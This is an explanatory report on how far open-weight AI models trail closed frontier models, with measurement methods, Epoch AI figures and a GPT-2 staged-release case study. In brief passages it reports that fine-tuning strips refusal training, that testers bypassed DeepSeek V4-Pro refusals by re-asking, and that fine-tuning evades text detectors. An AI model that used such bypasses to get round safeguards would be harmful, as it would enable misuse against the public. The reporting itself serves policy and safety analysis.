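# How far openly released AI models trail the research frontier, from GPT-2 to 2026

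## What the lag is and why it is measured

The open-weight lag is the time between when the most capable AI models reach a given level of ability and when a model that anyone can download reaches the same level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on their own computers and sell access. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others have published models that people can run where they like. The lag affects how long governments and security teams have to prepare once a new capability appears, and how much ability users give up when they choose a model they can run themselves. A common estimate of the lag is a year or two.

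### Models, weights and benchmarks

A trained AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. It turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes the usual structure as layers of simple processing units, with connections of varying strength between them. Each strength is a number called a weight. Instead of setting the weights by hand, developers feed the model examples, billions or trillions of them for a leading system, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The finished model consists of these weights, which the magazine TIME calls "long lists of numbers", and a comparatively short program for running them.

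Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a huge body of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model for its intended use, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and usually also trains it to decline harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues estimate that acquiring the resources to build a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Using the finished model, called inference, takes far less computing per answer. A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore gives recipients the result of training, and they need only enough computing for inference.

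Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days of continuous use. Models trained with more compute have generally been more able, so compute can stand in for ability where test results are missing. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, compared open and closed models in 2024 by both compute and test scores. TIME noted in its account of that work that open models sometimes match closed ones with less compute, because training methods have become more efficient.

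A benchmark is a more direct gauge. It is a standardised test with fixed tasks and a scoring rule, in a subject such as mathematics, general knowledge or programming. Readers can compare two models' scores on the same benchmark, regardless of who built the models or when they appeared. Bengio and colleagues warn that such results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. The lag in real work could be longer or shorter than the lag computed from benchmark scores.

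### From hosted services to published weights

When someone types a question into ChatGPT, it goes to computers that OpenAI controls, which send back text. The model's weights stay on those computers. Other companies can build products on the same model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests to it, but they do not get the weights either. A model is closed if outsiders can use it only in these ways or not at all. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run it without telling the developer, and can change its behaviour by training it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning.

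Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Only the developers could study fully closed models such as Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher. The second level is staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps. The third is hosted access through a simple interface, as with the image generator Midjourney, and the fourth is API access, as with OpenAI's GPT-3 when it first came out. The fifth is downloadable models whose developers withhold some other component, such as the training data. The sixth is fully open models such as BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built in public. Each step towards openness lets outsiders examine more and leaves the developer with less control.

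People often call any downloadable model "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, whose definition has long been the standard for ordinary software, requires more than that. Version 1.0 of its AI definition, published in October 2024, requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose and to study, modify and share it. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot share, but they must describe the data and disclose where they came from.

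Meta's Llama models do not meet this definition. Meta publishes the weights but, as TIME reported in November 2024, neither the training data nor the training code. Users must also accept a policy that forbids military and various harmful uses, which is hard to reconcile with the freedom to use the system for any purpose. Meta told TIME that it disagreed with the new definition and that no single definition of open-source AI exists. In *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (Stanford HAI, 2026), James Landay, a director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls releasing only the weights "open distribution": people can run the model, but they cannot see how its developer built it or why it behaves as it does.

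The lag concerns open-weight models, because a person who has a model's weights can run it and remove its restrictions. Every strictly open-source model is also open-weight, so the lag for strictly open-source models must be at least as long.

### Control before and after release

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can track users, watch for risky behaviour and limit the rate of requests. It can also run classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers for harmful content, and ban people who keep trying to get such content. When someone finds a way round the safeguards, the developer can repair them for every user at once, or take the model down if the repair fails. A government can also force a developer to take a model down. According to Stanford HAI, a US Commerce Department export-control order made Anthropic take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable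 5, fully offline.

Almost none of these safeguards come with a downloaded model. Rate limits, bans and output filters work because requests pass through the developer's servers, and *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a paper on the security of transparent language models, lists all three as defences that fail once a user runs a model locally. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, so the refusals remain after download, but further training can often remove them with little effort. Sometimes no further training is needed. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on a set of hacking tasks. The model occasionally refused, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

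Licence terms are even less effective. Meta's policy forbade military use, yet research institutes with ties to China's armed forces built a military tool on an older Llama model, according to a Reuters report that TIME cited in 2024. Meta could not recall the model. A developer that discovers a fault after release can publish a better version, but people who have the earlier files can keep them and pass on copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that what a developer does before release matters more because release is irreversible.

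Developers have only partial control over hosted models too. Many people have found "jailbreaks", ways of phrasing a request that get past a closed model's safeguards, and Landay points out that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Weights can also leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and Solaiman records that they leaked 12 days later. A developer keeps partial control over a hosted model as long as the weights stay secret, but permanently loses control over the copies once it publishes them.

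### The benefits of openness

The permanence that worries governments is valuable to users. A company that builds a product on a hosted model depends on a supplier that may change or retire the model, and the order against Anthropic shows that the supplier may be forced to do so. Landay describes the people who relied on the affected models as caught in the middle. Nobody can take an open-weight model away from a user who has the hardware to run it. AISI counts this stability among the real benefits of open weights, even though its concern in the same publication is misuse.

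Openly released models also offer privacy, because an organisation with sensitive records can run them on its own premises and send nothing to the developer. The models keep working where the internet connection is poor or absent. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that security teams can run and adapt such models on their own infrastructure to look for vulnerabilities and respond to attacks, and so depend less on a few suppliers.

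Open-weight models also tend to be cheap to use. Any company with the hardware can sell access to a published model, so hosts compete on price. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. At advertised prices, Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The difference was smaller for a second pair, with Opus 4.6 at $15.17 and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at $6.12.

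Developers can also fine-tune an open-weight model for a language or a profession that a large company has little commercial reason to serve. Elizabeth Seger of the British think tank Demos told TIME that AI in India's public services runs almost entirely on open-source models. Adaptation also lets more people decide what a model may and may not do, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) lists first among the benefits. The paper's claims about innovation are more cautious, because open models may be harder to improve over time than closed ones.

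Researchers also benefit, though how much depends on what the developer publishes. With the weights, they can study how a model arrives at its outputs, test ways of reducing bias and develop better filters for harmful content. To answer some questions, they also need the training data. Critics of Stable Diffusion 2 could look for bias and possible copyright infringement only because they could examine its training data.

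All of these benefits depend on hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of a personal computer. Most people who want a model of that size will rent it from a hosting company. They still benefit from price competition, but their data again go to an outside company.

### The lag defined

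Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. In January a closed model called Alder answers 60 of them correctly. In September another closed model, Birch, answers 75. In November a developer publishes the weights of a third model, Cedar, which answers 60. The lag at a score of 60 is ten months, from January to November. The capability gap in November is a different quantity, the 15 points between Birch and Cedar. The lag at a score of 75 is still unknown in November, but it will be more than two months because no open-weight model has reached that score yet.

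The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the calculation as a formula:

gap = D − T

Here D is the release date of the open model, with score S, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or more. For Cedar, D is November and T is January. The formula measures past lags, so it does not guarantee that an open-weight model will match Birch ten months after September.

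Governments and security teams want to know how long a capability will exist only in closed models, because during that time defenders with access to those models can find and repair weaknesses before the capability circulates without safeguards. AISI calls this the preparation time. Seger told TIME that if the gap keeps widening, dangerous abilities will show up first in closed models, which are easier to regulate, but if it narrows, governments will have to think harder about open models, which have no central party to regulate. Developers use the lag to judge how much risk a release would add, given what people can already do.

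This report tests the claim that open releases trail the frontier by a year or two. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI told TIME in 2024 that the best open model performed as well as closed ones "with a lag of about one year", and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* counts 23 months from the publication of GPT-3 in May 2020 to OPT-175B, an equally good model from Meta. Latent Space's 2022 essay *How Open Source is eating AI* gives two years for image generation, with a question mark.

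Published figures for the lag vary with the case and the measure, from zero for models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which came out openly on the day it was announced, to almost three years. Recent figures are short, with Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* giving an average of four months since January 2026.

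## How to measure the lag

The measured lag depends heavily on when an analyst counts a model as open, when they count the frontier as having reached a given level, and how they decide that two models are at the same level. For one OpenAI model, counting from the announcement instead of the start of sales adds almost four months to the lag. One open-weight model of January 2026 was about six months behind the frontier by test scores, but by training compute it had not yet caught up with a model from March 2023.

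### The open date

The first date an analyst needs to measure the lag is the day on which outsiders could first download the model's weights. Access through a website or an API does not count, however many people have it. Solaiman distinguishes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open, which help identify this date. A model can move along this scale over time, but Solaiman classifies each system by its original release, so GPT-2 appears under staged release although anyone can now download it.

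In a staged release, each version needs its own date. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published the largest version on 5 November, according to the model table that Epoch AI published with its 2026 estimate. The smaller versions released in between do not count as a release of the largest version, because its test results do not apply to them. Using the February date would place the largest version's public release 264 days too early.

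Some developers give the weights only to people who apply for them, as Meta did with OPT-175B. Solaiman calls this gating and treats it as separate from the method of release, because a developer can gate a hosted model, an API or a download. Gating works best when the developer runs the model and can withdraw access. Gating a download makes the weights harder to get but is unreliable, because researchers share files with colleagues without the developer seeing. A security agency therefore has good reason to count such a model as open from the day the first applicant receives it, but the model is still closed to a company that would not qualify for access.

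Licences raise a similar problem. Epoch AI sorts open weights into three groups: unrestricted, restricted use and non-commercial. Mistral Large 2, for example, is non-commercial. A business that wants to build a product on an open-weight model should measure the lag to the first model it may lawfully use. Someone who studies misuse should count non-commercial models too, because criminals will ignore the licence.

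The same reasoning applies to leaks, such as the 2023 leak of Meta's first LLaMA models. A determined person can get the weights from the day of a leak, so that is the relevant date for security. Lawful users gain nothing until the developer publishes the weights. The simplest case is a model that anyone may download from the start under a permissive licence, because it has a single open date that anyone can check.

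Solaiman distinguishes between a model, the material outsiders need to analyse its risks, such as the training data, and the material that helps them replicate it, such as training code and a technical paper. A researcher who wants to know when others could rebuild a model should therefore use the date the developer published the replication material. Developers can publish this material before or after the weights, and some never do.

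### The frontier date

A capability first exists when the developer finishes training the model. That date is the best starting point for comparing open-weight models with laboratories' internal models, but outsiders seldom know it. Solaiman notes that when a company keeps a fully trained system closed, only a small group inside the company may know it exists. Estimates therefore have to start from a later, public date, so they understate the lag behind the laboratories' best internal models.

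The next possible date is that of the paper or announcement, when a developer first claimed a capability in public. Some models have no later date. DeepMind's Gopher and Google's PaLM were among the largest language models of their time, but Epoch AI lists both as unreleased, so an analyst who accepted only models on sale would have to drop them. However, outsiders cannot check the announced results, and developers can pick the most flattering examples to show.

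Many developers then give selected testers access or offer a preview. Independent testing can begin at this point. Preparation time also starts, but only for organisations with early access.

General sale is the latest of the four dates, so it gives the shortest lag. The date is public and easy to verify, and it is the right one for a customer choosing between a hosted model and a download.

OpenAI's o3 shows how much the choice of starting date can matter. OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024 and began selling access through its API on 16 April 2025. It scores 147.27 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's measure of overall ability. According to the May 2026 table, the first open-weight model to score higher was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026. The lag was 286 days (about nine months) from the start of sales and 403 days (about thirteen months) from the announcement.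 The longer figure assumes that the model announced in December was as good as the one sold in April, but only the April version has a score.

### The yardstick

The simplest way to measure the lag is to count the months until an open-weight model matched a single well-known model, such as GPT-4. The result depends on which version of GPT-4 is used and what counts as a match. The first version, from March 2023, has an ECI score of 125.96 in the May 2026 table. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model to score higher, in July 2024, which agrees with the 16 months that TIME reported. In its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI put the lag at about 14 months because it counted DeepSeek-V2 as a match, since that model's score of 125 was not statistically different from GPT-4's 126. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores only 121.80, which Meta's Llama 3-70B passed in April 2024, ten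 months after that version came out.

A comparison with one model works best when that model was the first to do something important. It doesn't support a general estimate well, because an analyst can choose a model that gives a long or a short lag.

A single benchmark is more systematic, but the result depends heavily on the subject. In an older comparison, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 led Microsoft's Phi-4, then the best downloadable model, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by 29 points on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark MATH. Percentages also become less informative as models improve, because two models that answer nearly every question correctly will have almost the same score even if one is much better at harder problems.

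A composite index reduces both problems by combining many benchmarks. The ECI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each test-taker together. This allows the index to compare models that took different tests and to cover years in which the usual benchmarks changed. An index is therefore the best choice for a general estimate of the lag, but it can hide large differences between fields and is of little use for assessing a single dangerous skill.

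ECI scores also change after publication, because Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in. The July 2025 version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 scored 134.84 in Epoch AI's October 2025 table and 140.60 in its May 2026 table. Scores used in the same calculation should therefore come from the same edition of the table.

Another option is to rank models by human preference votes. Visitors to a website put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The votes reflect the questions people ask, and a developer cannot look up the right answers in advance. But voters also respond to tone and length, and few of them can tell which of two difficult proofs is correct. Votes are suitable for measuring the lag between chat assistants but are weak evidence of whether an open-weight model can do expert work.

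Where test results are missing, an analyst can often estimate training compute from model size and the amount of training data. A developer also cannot raise this measure by preparing the model for a particular test. In July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-4 in both test scores, as measured by the ECI, and training compute. Meta had trained it with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4.

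Training compute and ability scores have since diverged. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over a quarter of its figure for GPT-4. By compute, Kimi K2.5 had still not reached the frontier of almost three years earlier, yet it scores 22 points more than GPT-4's first version. Compute figures for closed models are also rough. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a more than fivefold range. Compute now shows how far open developers trail closed ones in resources, but it is no longer a good measure of the lag in ability.

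### How Epoch AI calculates the lag

The most thorough general estimate comes from Epoch AI and covers the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Its analysts repeated the same steps for every day in that period:

1. They found the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those available by that day.
2. They compared it with each of the models that had held the highest score overall at some earlier date.
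3. They decided which of those earlier leaders the open-weight model had plausibly caught up with.
4. They found the most recent date on which one of those models was still the leader, and counted the days since then.

The published lag is the average of these daily figures. The third step is the difficult one because an ECI score is an estimate. The score depends on which benchmarks were used to test the model and partly on chance, so a small gap between two models' scores may not reflect a real difference in ability.

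Epoch AI uses bootstrap samples to estimate how much its scores depend on which benchmark results happened to be available. A computer draws results at random from the full collection until it has a new collection of the same size. It can draw the same result more than once, so some results appear several times and others not at all. The analysts then refit the whole index to the new collection, which gives every model a slightly different score. They repeat this many times to see how much the scores vary.

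The samples are paired, so the analysts compare two models only within the same sample, because many errors affect both models. If a sample omits a benchmark on which all the recent models did badly, their scores may all rise together without changing the order of any two models. Comparing the models' separate uncertainty ranges does not account for these shared errors. In the May 2026 table, the range for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 (148.44 to 159.28) overlaps the range for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro (155.08 to 165.39), but the overlap alone does not show how often Kimi K2.6 scores higher within the same sample.

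An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it is ahead of the earlier closed leader in at least 5% of the paired samples. With 1,000 samples, an open-weight model that wins in 60 has caught up, even though the closed model wins in the other 940, but one that wins in only 40 has not. The rule treats two models as level unless the closed one is significantly better at the 5% level.

This rule favors the open-weight model when scores are uncertain, so poor data make the lag look shorter. A model with few benchmark results has a score that varies more between samples, which makes it easier for the model to win 5% of them. The rule suits a government that wants to know whether an open-weight model might already have a certain level of ability. A customer who wants to know which model is probably better needs a stricter test.

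Epoch AI's average lag of four months depends on the 5% rule. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's. The average capability gap was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), the same as the gap between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Epoch AI expects its figures to be somewhat too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

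### A worked example: Kimi K2.6

The strict version of the calculation needs only scores and dates. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.60, on 20 April 2026. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025 and which scored 153.45. The previous highest score for a closed model was 150.21, by GPT-5 Pro. The lag is therefore the 153 days between the two releases, or about five months.

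One could also count from 7 October 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, the last leader that Kimi K2.6 overtook. That gives 195 days, the age of GPT-5 Pro when Kimi K2.6 came out. But the lag is by definition the time that closed models had been ahead of Kimi K2.6 when it came out, which is 153 days.

The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it falls at once. On 21 April the best open-weight model was still Kimi K2.6, and the frontier had passed its level 154 days earlier, so the lag had grown from 153 days to 154. By 28 May, the end of the period that Epoch AI studied, it had reached 191 days.

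The same calculation for the whole period uses three open-weight models, with release dates as the frontier dates:

| Period in 2026 | Best open-weight model | ECI score | First closed model above it | Lag on first and last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.46 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 260 and 285 days |
| 27 January–19 April | Kimi K2.5 | 148.22 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 173 and 255 days |
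| 20 April–28 May | Kimi K2.6 | 151.60 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 153 and 191 days |

The table leaves out GLM-5.1, which Z.ai released on 7 April, because its form of release is missing from the Epoch AI data. Including it would not change the lags, because GPT-5 was also the first closed model to score above GLM-5.1's 149.94.

The release of Kimi K2.6 cut the lag from 255 days on 19 April to 153 days on 20 April. Both figures are correct, but neither describes the usual lag, so an average over many days is better than a figure for one date.

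The three periods average 213 days, or seven months, which is a month more than Epoch AI's own strict estimate of six. Because only three open-weight releases determine the result, a small difference in how an analyst dates or classifies a model can shift it noticeably. The average gap from the same scores is 8.2 points, which matches the published figure of 8.

The method also affects comparisons between years. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had been three months behind on average since January 2023. The detailed result was 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), with an average gap of 7 points (interval 0 to 14). In that study, Epoch AI averaged over scores instead of days. For each score, it measured how long after the frontier an open-weight model reached it, again treating small differences as a tie.

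Kimi K2.6 shows the difference between averaging over scores and averaging over days. If we again leave GLM-5.1 aside, its release raised the best open-weight score from 148.22 to 151.60. The frontier had passed the lower part of that range with GPT-5 (256 days earlier), a narrow band above 150 with GPT-5 Pro (195 days), and the rest with Gemini 3 Pro (153 days). Without an allowance for ties, an average over scores would include all three lags from this one release. It would omit the days after the release on which the lag grew again, which an average over days includes.

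Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of four months is too close to the earlier estimate of three to show that open-weight models have fallen further behind. Four months is well within the earlier estimate's interval, and the two studies calculated the average differently.

### From points to months

The capability gap and the lag describe the same difference in two ways, and the speed of progress links them. Let F(t) be the highest score of any model on day t. If the lag is L, the best open-weight model on day t has the score that the frontier had at the earlier date t − L. The capability gap is therefore:

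capability gap = F(t) − F(t − L)

This is the amount by which the frontier has risen during the lag. If the frontier rises at a steady rate, the equation becomes:

capability gap = rate of progress × lag

The record score rose from 128.91 points, set by GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, to 159.35, set by GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026. That is 30.4 points in 710 days, or between 15 and 16 points a year. At 15 points a year, a gap of 8 points corresponds to 6.4 months, which is close to the six months that Epoch AI found with the strict rule.

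The formula also works reasonably well for single days. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the highest score was GPT-5.4 Pro's 157.73, so the gap was 6.1 points. At 15 points a year, that gives a lag of 4.9 months, and the actual lag was 5.0. On 28 May the gap was 7.75 points, which gives 6.2 months against an actual 6.3. The formula was less accurate on 19 April, the day before Kimi K2.6 was released, when it gave 7.6 months and the actual lag was 8.4. It assumes the frontier rises at a steady rate, but the frontier rises in jumps when companies release new models.

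The headline figure of four months does not fit the formula. To gain 8 points in four months, the frontier would have to rise by 24 points a year, but it rose by 15. The 5% rule explains the difference. At 15 points a year, the frontier gains only 5 points in four months, so the rule in effect counts an open-weight model as level when it is about 3 points behind. Dividing 8 points by four months therefore overstates the speed of progress.

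By this formula, the lag also falls when the frontier advances faster, even if the gap stays the same. If progress at the frontier doubled to 30 points a year and the gap stayed at 8 points, the lag would fall to 3.2 months. Open-weight models would be no closer to the best closed ones in ability, but defenders would have half as much time to prepare. A falling lag therefore shows that open developers are catching up only if the gap is falling too.

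### The same question with another index

The figures from yaroslavvb use the Intelligence Index, which also combines several benchmarks and comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The calculation, dated 17 June 2026, covers 324 open-weight models and gives a lag for each of the 23 that scored higher than every earlier open-weight model.

On this measure, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. The shortest lag was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the longest was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

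The 3.4-month figure is close to Epoch AI's four months, but the two measure different things. yaroslavvb measures the lag only on the day of a release, when it is lowest, which makes the result shorter than a daily average. But the calculation makes no allowance for error in the scores, so an open-weight model has to equal the closed model's score to count as level. This tends to make the result longer than under the 5% rule.

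The closest equivalent from the ECI data is Kimi K2.6's lag of 153 days, or five months, on its release day, more than a month and a half longer than the 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. Part of the difference may be real, since GLM-5.2 is a later model from another company. Epoch AI's May table has no score for GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it cannot show how much of the difference comes from the index.

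DeepSeek V3 appears in both indexes, and its lag differs greatly between them. The first closed model to reach its level on the Intelligence Index was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, which gives a lag of 9.8 months. On the ECI, DeepSeek V3 scores 133.13 and Claude 3 Opus scores 126.97. The frontier did not pass 133.13 until OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek published its model 105 days later, on 26 December, so the lag on the ECI was about three and a half months.

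The age of the models may explain some of this. yaroslavvb applies the current version of the Intelligence Index to every model. Its benchmarks are hard enough to separate the best systems of 2026, and models from 2023 solve so little of them that their ranking is partly chance. Solar Mini, an early open-weight model, ranked above models that were clearly stronger at the time, and yaroslavvb removed it from the list by hand. The rankings of DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Opus, both from 2024, may have the same problem to a lesser degree. The ECI is probably a better guide for older models because it also draws on the easier benchmarks that people used at the time.

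## GPT-2: a developer that released in stages

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and published the full version that November, almost nine months later. It already had the weights in February but chose to release them in four stages, from the smallest version to the largest. By August, about six months after the announcement, a group at Brown University had trained and published a similar model.

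| Month in 2019 | Version released | Published with it | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | Technical paper, code for generating text | None |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detector | About 3 months |
| August | 774 million | Report on the release, model-sharing agreement | About 6 months |
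| November | 1.5 billion | Stronger detector, updated report | Almost 9 months |

The timeline comes from *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the release. OpenAI's first posts gave slightly lower parameter counts, so other writers at the time called the smallest version the 117-million-parameter model.

### Why OpenAI held the model back

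OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full version set records on several language tests without any training for them. On LAMBADA, in which a model must supply the last word of a passage, it was right 63% of the time, compared with the previous record of 59%. It could also continue any opening a user gave it. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable, although it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

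OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It therefore withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions.

OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce its results. It hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what researchers should publish. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right.

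Progress elsewhere influenced OpenAI's later releases of GPT-2. When OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, it judged the risk of misuse to be higher than for the smallest version but much lower than for the full one. It also believed that many others could already train a model of that quality, so withholding it would have achieved little.

### What OpenAI learned in nine months

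OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested how extremists might use the model.

Partners could use the model only for approved research and could not pass it on. They had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. The arrangement let outsiders test the full model before its release. But adding partners was slow because OpenAI had to negotiate each agreement separately, and it also raised the risk of a leak.

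In an early Cornell survey, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the GPT-2 articles from a larger set. In August OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

The Cornell researchers then replaced the human selection with an automatic filter, which is closer to how a spammer would work, and asked readers to score the text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version, released in May, scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the full model. That comparison fairly measures what the November release added, but a developer that always compares a model with its own previous release can take a large risk in small steps. The full version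 scored 0.84 points higher than the May version.

Text from the larger versions of GPT-2 was harder to detect. OpenAI first tried a simple program that classified texts by their words and word pairs. When GPT-2 chose among all possible next words, the program correctly classified 88% of texts for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, where guessing would give 50%. When GPT-2 chose only among the 40 most likely words, the figures were 97% and 93%. A stronger detector, which OpenAI built by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa, was about 95% accurate for the largest version.

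An accuracy of 95% is too low for a website to rely on. Suppose a site receives 10,000 posts, 100 of them written by a machine. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds will catch 95 of the machine's posts but also flag 495 that people wrote. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. An abuser can also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model. In one OpenAI test, fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews lowered the detector's accuracy from 83–85% to 76%.

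The Middlebury group showed that GPT-2 could be misused by fine-tuning it on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts, which led it to produce propaganda mostly consistent with each ideology. To see whether anyone was attempting such misuse, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, and a few explicit plans. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI found no code for carrying out their ideas.

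These observations are good evidence about amateurs, who tend to talk in public. They reveal little about intelligence agencies or organised criminals, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

Nine months was also a short time to judge the original fear. Looking back on the release in 2024, Jack Clark, who worked on it at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, drew a comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

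### The dispute over publication

*The hacker learns to trust*, a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, reported that much of the reaction in the press and on Twitter dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, set out the arguments for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), because he thought they had received little serious attention. He did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

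The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called for GPT-2 to be published in full. It placed GPT-2 in a series of language models that researchers were adapting to other tasks, and described it as a larger version of OpenAI's earlier GPT. Some people compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had made fake pictures easier to make. Another essay in the magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, rejected that comparison, arguing that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

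The most practical objection was that people trying to detect machine-written text need the model too. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built GROVER, a similar model that writes fake news. Their largest version recognised text from GROVER models with 92% accuracy, and they argued that developers should therefore release large generators.

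Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release would help defenders, but said it would also make misuse possible and that no detector was reliable enough to prevent that misuse. They also found that RoBERTa, which is not designed to write text, made a better detector than a GPT-2 model of the same size. If this is generally true, defenders may need only samples of a model's output to build a detector. OpenAI had published such samples for all four versions in May, six months before it released the full weights.

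### Two attempts to rebuild GPT-2

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had trained his own model with 1.5 billion weights. He planned to publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on it. Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud, which gives researchers free computing, let him train it for about a week on a machine more powerful than OpenAI's.

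Leahy had OpenAI's paper but not its training code, so he had to guess at some of the settings. The usual way to compare such models is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text it has not seen:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual word at position i. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

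With OpenAI's help, Leahy found that his model was much weaker than GPT-2. His *Addendum* reports a perplexity of 43.79 on a set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2, and 109.47 on LAMBADA, compared with 8.63. Leahy thought his model was probably less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. Although his model had as many weights as the full GPT-2, publishing it would not have ended the lag.

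An hour's conversation with Clark and two other OpenAI researchers did not convince Leahy to withhold the model. He decided not to publish it after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Leahy concluded that researchers should get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before someone builds a truly dangerous system. Some LessWrong readers replied that the gesture was purely symbolic because the model was so weak.

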